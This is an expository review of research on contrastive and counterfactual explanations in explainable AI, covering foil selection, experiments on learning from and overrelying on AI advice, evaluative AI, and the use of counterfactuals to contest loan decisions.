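Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, gave 200 adults 15 short stories to find out how listeners infer which alternative a person has in mind. In one story, Frank wants the room to be cooler. The air conditioning works better than an open window, but Sally opens the window. Someone who asks why she did could mean "rather than turning on the air conditioning" or "rather than leaving it to Frank".

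One group of participants picked the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups read the same stories, and each answered a different question. One group said what could happen next, another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third said what could have happened instead. The third group's answers predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that listeners revise their view of the situation once they know the outcome. For example, Frank seems as likely as Sally to do something before anyone acts, but once Sally has opened the window, the natural alternative is that she would have turned on the air conditioning.

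Asking what could have happened instead is nearly the same as asking for a foil, so some correlation is to be expected. Also, no real questioner had a foil in mind, so the experiment shows how much listeners agree with each other, not how often they identify a questioner's foil correctly.

Four language models did the same task. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters usually picked the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two models with 7 billion parameters did so in 6 and 5 stories, about what guessing among three options would give. The models' choices of foil were also not reliably consistent with their own answers about what could have happened instead. Newer models may do better, but for now Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

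### Asking, taking the runner-up or covering everything

Asking the person for her foil is the most direct method, and Winikoff recommends it too. It adds a step to every explanation, and it only works if she can say what she expected. She may also name something that was never possible. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, describe a smart-home owner who expects a rule to fire after someone has deleted it. She needs to know that the rule is gone, and comparing two possible outcomes would not tell her that. So a system that asks for a foil also has to check it, as Winikoff's does for software agents.

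Instead of asking the user, a system can use the classifier's second most likely class as the foil. This takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already scored every class. Van der Waa and colleagues did this in all their tests of foil trees, but they acknowledged that the second most likely class may not be the contrast the user wants. They suggested letting users name the foil, or having the system learn from feedback which foil people ask about in which situations.

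The model's second choice is a poor guess at the alternative a person has in mind when the person's own answer is very different from the model's. Suppose a model labels a picture "husky" and its second choice is "malamute", a similar breed. An explanation of how huskies differ from malamutes doesn't help someone who thinks the animal is a wolf. Yet people who disagree this much with a model are the most likely to want an explanation.

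A third option is to cover every possible foil, as Winikoff's method does when the user names none. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) deals with systems that reach conclusions by weighing arguments against each other. Its method also has the system work out the set of foils, and assumes that there is at least one.

This makes it less likely that the explanation will miss the person's foil, but it gives up much of the brevity that made contrast attractive. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Elmo drinks water because he is thirsty and hates tea. Someone who only wonders why he didn't choose tea doesn't need to know that he is thirsty. With a thousand possible labels, nearly all of the answer would be useless to the person asking. Even a complete list leaves out foils that the system does not recognise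 as possible, such as the action of the deleted rule.

### Predicting what the person expected

Herbold and colleagues try to predict the foil. Their program explains automated homes and offices, where a rule carries out an action when certain conditions hold. If an error has occurred, the program takes the last rule that fired before the error as the one the user expected. Otherwise, it ranks the existing rules by up to four scores:

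- how far the rule's conditions overlap with those of the rule that fired, if one did
- whether the user created the rule
- how often the rule fires
- how often the program has explained the rule before

To illustrate the overlap, they describe one rule that turns on the air conditioning if the room is above 25 degrees, someone is in it and it is summer, and another that turns on a fan if the first two conditions hold. The rules share two of three conditions, so the overlap is 2/3. The example also shows why similarity is not enough to identify the foil. Whenever the conditions for the air conditioning hold, so do those for the fan, so the fan should also be running and cannot be the foil.

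Finding the right foil doesn't guarantee a contrastive answer either. To explain why one action occurred instead of another, the program's template lists every condition of the rule that fired, including any shared with the expected rule.

Three of the four scores describe what the user was used to before the event, so they don't depend on the outcome. Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest that the program would guess better if it also considered the outcome. Herbold and colleagues tested the program in four scenarios to demonstrate that it was feasible, but the tests don't establish how often it finds the foil a real user has in mind.

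Settling on a single foil can limit what people learn, even when it is the right one. In a study of 340 adults, *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* compared explanations that focus on who did something with explanations that focus on what they did it to. Participants who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering other patterns that also predicted the outcome. A system that chooses the foil therefore influences which patterns people overlook.

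### Buçinca and colleagues' framework

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of predicted foils in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They worried that people who rely on AI advice don't get better at making decisions themselves, even when the advice comes with an informative explanation. They thought one reason was that unilateral explanations ignore what the person would have chosen.

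They had to pick the best exercise for a fictional person. For example, Natalie is 62 and retired, takes little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes group activities and being indoors. The choices are aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. The AI suggests pilates. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The unilateral explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and that people usually do it indoors and in groups.

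Four modules produce the contrastive explanation.

**The task model** supplies the fact. It describes how well an exercise y suits a person x with a list of numbers, g(x, y), covering intensity, goals and preferences. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The researchers set the weights using 322 comparisons of two exercises, made by an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.

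The human model supplies the foil. It has the same form, but its weights come from 100 answers by 20 people recruited online. In 69 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer, where guessing would be right half the time. It makes the same prediction for everyone, although people's answers varied a good deal.

**The contrast module** works out the difference, using the expert's weights w:

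Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two lists number by number without adding the results. Suppose pilates scores 3 for flexibility, 1 for building muscle and 1 for being indoors, while resistance training scores 1, 2 and 1. Then Δ is +2 for flexibility, −1 for muscle and 0 for being indoors. Flexibility favours the fact, muscle favours the foil, and the explanation leaves out being indoors. This is the same subtraction used to explain the lender's decisions.

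The presentation module is a language model, GPT-4, which turns the result into prose. It also adds facts that a reader may need, such as the fact that cardio exercise helps with weight loss. One of the researchers checked the texts and found few errors, mostly mistakes about whether someone preferred to be indoors or outdoors.

The human model's weights determine which foil to discuss but are not used in the subtraction, so the explanation does not reflect why people choose that foil. It corrects their mistake if they pick resistance training because they forget about flexibility, but it does not address their reason if they think pilates is too easy to do any good.

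When the human model's top choice matched the AI's suggestion, the system used the human model's second most likely choice as the foil. In a separate check on 50 fictional people, the two models' top choices matched 60 per cent of the time. The claim that "many people" would choose the foil was therefore sometimes exaggerated.

### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 for the analysis. They excluded people who answered very quickly or very slowly. They also excluded people with AI support who scored below 20 per cent or chose the same exercise more than half the time. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The conditions were:

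- no AI support
- the AI's suggestion with a unilateral explanation
- a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil
- a contrastive explanation with a foil picked at random from the other six exercises
- a contrastive explanation given after the participant had chosen, with her own choice as the foil

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It answered 10 of the 14 questions correctly (71.4 per cent), whereas unaided people had been right about 30 per cent of the time in earlier trials. On the other four questions, it suggested the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest.

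The final test measured how much people had learned, and the results below are adjusted for their scores on the first test. The figures for overreliance come from the four questions the AI got wrong.

| Condition | Correct on the final test | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Participant's own foil | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

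People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The gain was modest, equal to 0.4 of an extra correct answer on a five-question test, but it came after only 14 tasks. Compared with having no AI, the gain was 0.65 standard deviations, though this figure is less reliable because the researchers excluded low scorers only from the groups with AI support.

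The gain in learning did not come with a significant loss of accuracy. During the 14 assisted tasks, people were right 56 per cent of the time with predicted foils, 57 per cent with their own foils and 58 per cent with unilateral explanations. All three groups would have done better if they had always followed the AI.

The comparison with unilateral explanations doesn't fully isolate the effect of contrast. GPT-4 received the features on which the expert's weights favoured each exercise when writing the contrastive explanations, but only the suggested exercise and a general list of what experts consider when writing the unilateral ones. The contrastive explanations therefore contained more of the expert's knowledge about each case. This probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since explanations with random foils had the same advantage and did little better than unilateral ones.

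### Did the choice of foil matter?

People learned more from predicted foils than from random ones, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the difference was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from their list usually suited some of the person's needs. In medicine, a random treatment would often be absurd, so the choice of foil could matter more there, though the experiment can't confirm this.

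No group received explanations that used the task model's runner-up as the foil, so the experiment does not show that predicting a human choice is better than this much simpler method. The two methods picked the same foil for about 63 per cent of 1,000 additional fictional people the researchers generated. An experiment comparing the methods would therefore need to be large, or to use only cases where they pick different foils.

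People did not learn significantly more from predicted foils than from their own. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of predicted foils, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.43, so a moderate advantage for prediction remains possible. One likely reason that people's own choices were not better foils is that anyone who agreed with the AI had no foil to enter and got a unilateral explanation instead, so the group using its own foils saw fewer contrasts.

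People who had the AI respond to their own choices felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw predicted foils. However, they had to commit to an answer and then read why the AI's was better. People might not mind if a system asked which alternatives they were considering before they decided. People who saw random foils were about as satisfied as those who saw predicted ones, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a system has found a good foil.

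Showing people a foil also made them more likely to choose it when they rejected the AI's suggestion, and random foils had about as much influence as predicted ones. This may help explain why contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, since whenever the AI was wrong, its foil was wrong too. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with AI support were right only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases in which the foil is better than the AI's suggestion.

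The benefit was uneven. Among people who saw predicted foils, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52 per cent on the final test, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. The final test came straight after the assisted tasks, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. The participants were lay people learning simple facts about exercise. Experts have less to learn from such facts, and some decisions, such as whom to hire, involve fewer clear facts.

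Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The nearest later test is *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), in which 85 students and recent graduates each used one of four chatbots to learn about an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One chatbot used a language model to predict a mistaken alternative that the user might have in mind, then explained how that alternative differed from the right answer. It also offered counterarguments and quiz questions.

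Students who used this chatbot did not do significantly better than those with an ordinary one. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations on the concept and about 0.75 on the puzzle, which is large but uncertain because each group had only about 21 people. The chatbots also differed in other ways, since the ordinary one gave longer answers and had no quizzes or summaries. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Buçinca and colleagues' finding. On the puzzle, only students whose chatbot gave them hints and let them work out the answer themselves did significantly better than those with the ordinary chatbot.

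## Do contrastive explanations help people understand and judge AI advice?

Suppose a doctor sees ten patients using an AI system that diagnoses seven of them correctly. On her own she would get five right. If she accepts every diagnosis because of the system's explanations, she gets seven right instead of five, but she also accepts all three wrong diagnoses. She might like the explanations and still be unable to predict the system's diagnosis for an eleventh patient.

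People often like contrastive and counterfactual explanations. The evidence that these explanations improve people's understanding of the model or their decisions is mixed, and there is very little evidence that they help people reject wrong advice. Systems that show evidence about every option, without recommending one, look more promising for that purpose. Because the findings differ by outcome, researchers need to measure separately whether people like an explanation, understand the model better, make more correct decisions, and reject wrong advice.

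### What people prefer

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, ran two studies of what people think of different explanations. In one, a decision tree predicted, among other things, whether a childcare centre would reject a child, put the child on a waiting list or give the child priority. The basic explanation followed the child's path through the tree. The contrastive explanation began with what someone might have expected instead. For example, children who already have good childcare are more likely to go on the waiting list (54 per cent) than to get priority (11 per cent), but nearly all of those in average health whose parents have challenging jobs get priority.

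Participants generally rated the contrastive explanations at least as highly as the basic ones, and valued the contrastive ones most when they had expected a different outcome. This fits Miller's view that people want explanations of what surprises them. The program took its foils from statistics about other children, and Maruf and colleagues do not claim that people actually had these foils in mind.

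In the other study, participants received a prediction of high or low risk of coronary heart disease. Each participant's goal was to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. They then chose among six follow-up questions. Whatever their goal, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a specific different prediction, which is the question a counterfactual explanation answers.

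Participants in both studies rated how useful they found the explanations, including for understanding the AI's reasoning. These ratings still measure how much people liked the explanations, because people can be wrong about how much they understand. Participants also rated how much the explanations made them want to act on a prediction, but a high rating is a drawback if the prediction is wrong.

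A larger study, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable result. It analysed how 698 American adults ranked six kinds of explanation. Each person imagined one situation, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a disappointing film recommendation. Three of the explanations used contrast. In the loan case, they compared the applicant with a customer who got a loan, with herself two years earlier, when she had a job and got a loan, or with a hypothetical version of herself who earned enough. In Miller's terms, the first two comparisons use surrogates and the third is a counterfactual explanation. The other explanations described similar customers who had also been refused, or listed every cause.

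Overall, the contrastive explanations were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand, and preferences varied with the situation and the person. The study cannot completely separate the effect of contrast from that of length, because all three contrastive explanations were short and the complete one was long. Some people may have wanted more detail about a decision that mattered to them.

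Preferences may also depend on a person's role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, says that doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. One possible reason is that a patient can use information about what would have changed the result, while a doctor making a diagnosis mainly needs to know whether the result is right.

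### Understanding the model

Some of the most favourable evidence on understanding comes from medical imaging. *GANterfactual* compared counterfactual images, which a network had altered so that the AI would change its output, with two methods that highlight the important parts of the original image. The researchers measured satisfaction, trust and whether participants, who were not experts in medicine or AI, formed a correct picture of how the AI worked. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that counterfactual images did significantly better than both kinds of highlighting on every measure, in a sample of 118 people. Highlighting shows where the evidence is but not what about it matters, so it may be a weak baseline.

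Contrastive explanations are less likely to show an advantage over equally clear explanations in words. In 2023, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne published four experiments with 731 participants in total. They compared counterfactual explanations, such as "if you had asked for a lower amount, your loan application would have been approved", with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". The AI's decisions were about either a familiar topic, alcohol and driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety.

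Participants found the counterfactual explanations more helpful than the causal ones, but were no better at predicting the AI's decisions with them. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the AI's, and the counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than the causal ones did. Celar and Byrne think counterfactuals give people more to consider because they bring to mind both what happened and what could have happened.

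Giving people more control over counterfactual explanations does not seem to improve understanding either. In a laboratory study in Karlsruhe, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues asked 64 students to work out how a classifier used five features, labelled A to E, to choose between two outputs (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026). The features had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

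Participants had half an hour to request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. For one group, the program that generated the counterfactuals kept the same settings throughout. For a second group, the program randomly varied which features it was more likely to change. A third group controlled these settings with sliders.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
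|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Participants with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did no better on the test, felt they understood less and were more frustrated. Scores were fairly high in every group, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference. Every group had counterfactuals, so the experiment shows only that control over them did not help, not how much the counterfactuals themselves helped.

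Winikoff mentions a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "Why?", but made people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This makes some sense, since blaming a driver usually means comparing what they did with what they should have done.

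### Decisions and wrong advice

In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive explanations in a system that advised people with diabetes on managing their condition. Some explanations gave a rule that separated the system's advice from an alternative, and others used examples to do the same. Compared with no explanation, the rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind improved their decisions. Both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

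This is the most direct evidence on whether contrastive explanations protect people against bad advice, and it suggests that they do not. They also did not reduce overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with exercise advice. However, Ahn and colleagues cite a study in which contrastive explanations helped people recognise emotions more accurately.

Recent experiments with other kinds of explanation show why people might follow wrong advice more often. None tested contrastive or counterfactual explanations, so they are evidence only about explanations that defend a recommendation. In one of three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time working alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an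 explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation from the model. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the predictions significantly more often than those who saw the prediction alone. Much of the extra agreement appeared to be with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

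Following AI advice more often sometimes improves decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. With an AI this accurate, agreeing with it more often will tend to improve people's results even if they can't tell good advice from bad. The same explanations could do harm if the AI were wrong more often than the people using it.

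### Evaluative AI

Miller himself has come to doubt that explaining a recommendation is the best way to support a decision. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines asking two friends for help. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This informal poll did not test which friend leads people to better decisions.

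Miller calls a system that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI". It need not recommend anything. The user chooses which options to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one. Miller bases this on research into how experts decide, which suggests that they use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. He intends it for decisions that have serious consequences and are rare enough for people to have time to explore the options.

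Miller groups contrastive explanation with Bluster's approach. A doctor who suspects flu can ask why the system predicts pneumonia rather than flu, but according to Miller the answer includes only evidence for pneumonia and against flu, so she doesn't learn what evidence supports flu.

Contrastive explanations don't have to be one-sided, though many systems produce ones that are. Buçinca and colleagues' system included the point that resistance training might build more muscle before explaining why it suggested pilates. But the system still selected which exercise to justify, and the rest of the explanation followed from that choice.

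A deeper difference between the two approaches is what they explain. In the question "Why did the system say pneumonia rather than flu?", the fact is the system's output, which certainly occurred. But the doctor wants to know what is wrong with the patient. She cannot yet ask why the patient has pneumonia rather than flu, because that assumes a diagnosis she has not made. Evaluative AI starts from the patient's symptoms and treats each disease as a hypothesis. It still compares alternatives, but does not assume that one is the fact and the others are foils.

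### How a system can weigh evidence for each option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a system of this kind. For each piece of evidence x and each hypothesis h, it calculates a weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The weight is positive if x is more likely when h is true than when it is false, negative if x is less likely, and zero if x is equally likely either way. The "not h" in the formula covers all the other hypotheses together, so each weight compares h with the broadest possible foil.

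For example, suppose that low, medium and high house prices are equally common, and that 10 per cent of low-priced houses and 60 per cent of both medium-priced and high-priced houses have a fireplace. Among houses that are not high-priced, 35 per cent have one. Using natural logarithms, a fireplace has a weight of log(0.60/0.35), or about 0.54, in favour of a high price. Someone who sees only this number may take the fireplace as a reason to choose "high" rather than "medium". But it has the same weight in favour of a medium price, and a weight of about −1.79 for a low one. A user who sees all three weights can tell that the fireplace only helps to rule out a low price.

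This is the same problem as with the crow's beak. Showing the evidence for every option solves it, because people can then make whichever comparison they need.

Le and colleagues tested the system in two experiments in which lay people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction. The three groups received different help:

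- the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it
- the weights for the AI's prediction, but not the prediction itself
- the weights for all three prices, and no prediction

Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each one was. The researchers scored each likelihood by its squared difference from the outcome, which was 1 for the right price and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores were better. For example, putting 80 points on the right price scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while putting them on a wrong one scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

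People who saw evidence for all three prices made better decisions than either of the other groups. They followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw the AI's prediction, but were slightly more likely to go against correct ones. The comparison between the two groups that saw no prediction is the most informative about contrast, because they differed only in whether they saw evidence for one price or for all three. The group that saw a prediction also saw less evidence, so comparing it with the first group doesn't show whether the extra evidence or the lack of a recommendation helped.

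Participants' written comments suggested that those who saw evidence for every price relied more on that evidence and less on their own knowledge. This is good if the evidence is sound, but a model that weighs the evidence badly could mislead them even if it never recommends anything.

### Later tests

In a later experiment, leaving out the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who explored without a recommendation took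 the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with a standard formula:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the proportion of real themes that a person finds, and F is the proportion of absent themes that she wrongly reports. Z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes about −2. A person with an H of 50 per cent and an F of 2 per cent has a c of about 1. A higher c means that she demands more evidence before reporting a theme.

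The baseline threshold in their analysis was 1.16. It fell by 0.19 with a recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. It still fell by 0.21 when tools for exploring alternatives were added. Only the group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group, with a fall of 0.09.

Benk and Miller call the lower thresholds a "hidden bias", but their results can also be interpreted more favourably. A c of zero means that someone makes both kinds of mistake equally often. At the baseline, people missed real themes far more often than they reported absent ones, and recommendations moved them slightly closer to zero. Whether this is good depends on which mistake is worse. If the task were to match suspects to evidence, as in Benk and Miller's opening example, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

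The medical evidence is more limited. The review of medical imaging reports a study with only ten participants, in which a "judicial" system that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped people judge when to trust the AI, compared with a single prediction. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which used simulated medical emergencies, participants ranked a display of relevant information as more effective than no AI support, whether or not it included a recommendation, and showed no clear preference between the two versions. Several said that a recommendation made them reconsider when it differed from their first decision, a benefit that is lost without recommendations.

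Evaluative AI also becomes unwieldy when there are many options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a version for skin conditions that first filters out unlikely diagnoses, then gives evidence for and against a few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. This keeps the display short, but a doctor could easily overlook a condition that the system wrongly removed.

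### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the number of options. Kölmel and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Benk and Miller all used tasks with two possible answers, where contrast adds little, as with the wolves and huskies. The same applies to Celar and Byrne's loan example, where "because you asked for a high amount" already implies that a lower amount might have been approved. Buçinca and colleagues had seven options and Le and colleagues had three, and both found benefits. Two experiments are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect contrast to help when there are more options.

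The choice of foil probably also matters. In most of these studies, the researchers or a program chose the foil. Maruf and colleagues found that contrastive explanations were most valuable to people who had expected a different outcome. If many participants had no alternative in mind, or agreed with the AI from the start, averaging over all participants could hide a real benefit for the rest.

The studies also differ in their participants. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer and then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the AI was wrong, disagreed with them and gave its explanation in words, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes a study in which explanations from a language model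 did not make doctors significantly more accurate, but did make them more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Most of the experiments on contrast used lay people, who may lack the knowledge to notice when an explanation is mistaken.

Explanations also help more when people can check them for themselves. Besides visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who also saw its written reasoning were right 72.5 per cent. The second group also corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for the first. A reader can follow a verbal argument step by step and find the flaw, which is much harder with a description of a visual pattern.

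Access to the underlying evidence may help in the same way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with an AI's prediction, an explanation and documents they could open. About two-thirds opened every document. Participants relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions when they used the documents. However, they chose when to open them, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the AI.

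## Can a contrastive explanation help someone contest a decision?

An applicant who is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with an income of £45,000 can try to earn more and apply again (recourse), or she can contest the refusal. The foil, the offer of a loan, is the same in both cases, but she needs different information for each.

Huang and Grote (2026) compare recourse with contesting a decision in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Someone seeking recourse accepts the past decision as sound, whereas someone contesting it suspects that something went wrong. The applicant has to find the error herself, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't, because errors can damage trust in it or expose it to legal claims.

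For recourse, the applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, whereas to contest the decision she often needs to know about things that should not have counted, such as her race, sex or age, which she can't easily change. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes. If the bank refused her because of her race, advice to earn more can even mislead her by implying that it is up to her to put things right.

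### Explanations and intuitions

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations for both purposes. They wrote, in a passage that Huang and Grote quote, that counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions" because they tell people which factors contributed to the result. However, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that Wachter and colleagues did not say when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

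The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas gave a more detailed account in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, an explanation helps people challenge a decision when they compare the explanation with their intuitions about how such decisions should be made. If the two clash, the model may have made a mistake.

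Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. The tree refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, and would be surprised that such a small change made any difference. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this does not show that the tree was wrong to refuse the applicant, though it is natural to think so.

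### When is a decision wrong?

Their argument depends on distinguishing two ways a decision can be correct. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is to lend if y is 1 and to refuse if it is 0. "Normatively" here means according to the bank's own principles, whether or not they are fair.

The bank cannot observe y in advance, so it has to rely on the applicant's features, x. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features repays. The bank also chooses a risk threshold, τ, the probability of repayment above which it is willing to lend. The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) is greater than τ and to refuse otherwise.

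Suppose that a bank's threshold τ is 0.8 and an applicant's probability of repaying, p(x), is 0.75. Refusing her is epistemically correct because her probability is below the threshold. But three out of four people with her features would have repaid, so most refusals like hers are normatively incorrect. A bank that accepts little risk will refuse many people who would have repaid, even if its model estimates p(x) perfectly.

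Real models are not perfect, and the bank does not know p(x) either. It has only the model's estimate, based on whatever data the bank has on file. The decision can therefore be epistemically incorrect because the estimate is wrong or because the data are. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest grounds for overturning a refusal to the weakest:

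| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features put her above the threshold. |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes the wrong decision for some set of features close to hers. |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some set of features close to hers, though the decisions may all be right. |

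If the bank's data about her are accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. The reverse implications do not hold. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so the lower two levels are weak evidence that it made one in her case.

An applicant may also object to the bank's principles, for example because she thinks the threshold is too high. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes them as challenges to a decision's justification rather than its explanation. A bank might explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, and justify it by saying that its responsible lending policy forbids such loans.

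### Two applicants on either side of the threshold

Suppose again that the threshold is 0.8. The model estimates that Anna has a 0.79 probability of repaying and Beth a 0.81 probability, so the bank refuses Anna and accepts Beth. They are identical except that Beth earns £100 a year more. Anna learns that she would have got the loan with Beth's income, and she argues that people so alike should get the same decision.

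If Anna is right about that, the bank has misjudged one of them. If people like Anna and Beth repay 85 per cent of the time, both should have got a loan, and the bank was wrong to refuse Anna. If they repay only 75 per cent of the time, neither should have got one, and the bank was wrong to accept Beth. Anna's explanation is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to work out which mistake the bank made. The bank could also make its decisions consistent by refusing them both.

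Beth could be a hypothetical applicant or a real customer. If she is real, her loan is a surrogate in Miller's sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider using real customers, but note that this could reveal their private data. Using a real customer would not help Anna anyway, because she still could not tell which decision was wrong.

They prove the general point with an example in which the true probability of repayment equals a single feature, x. The threshold is 0.5, and when x is below 0.5 the model's estimate is 2x. An applicant with an x of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal. With an x of 0.26, she would get an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. Both decisions should be refusals, so the model's only mistake is about the hypothetical applicant. (The paper uses 0.25 instead of 0.26, but this gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold.)

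Other explanations have the same limitation. LIME might indicate that a higher income lowers someone's estimated chance of repaying, when intuitively it should raise that chance. If LIME describes the model closely enough and the intuition is correct, some of the model's estimates must be wrong. But all of them might still be on the right side of the threshold, so the explanation establishes only somewhere inaccuracy, the lowest level.

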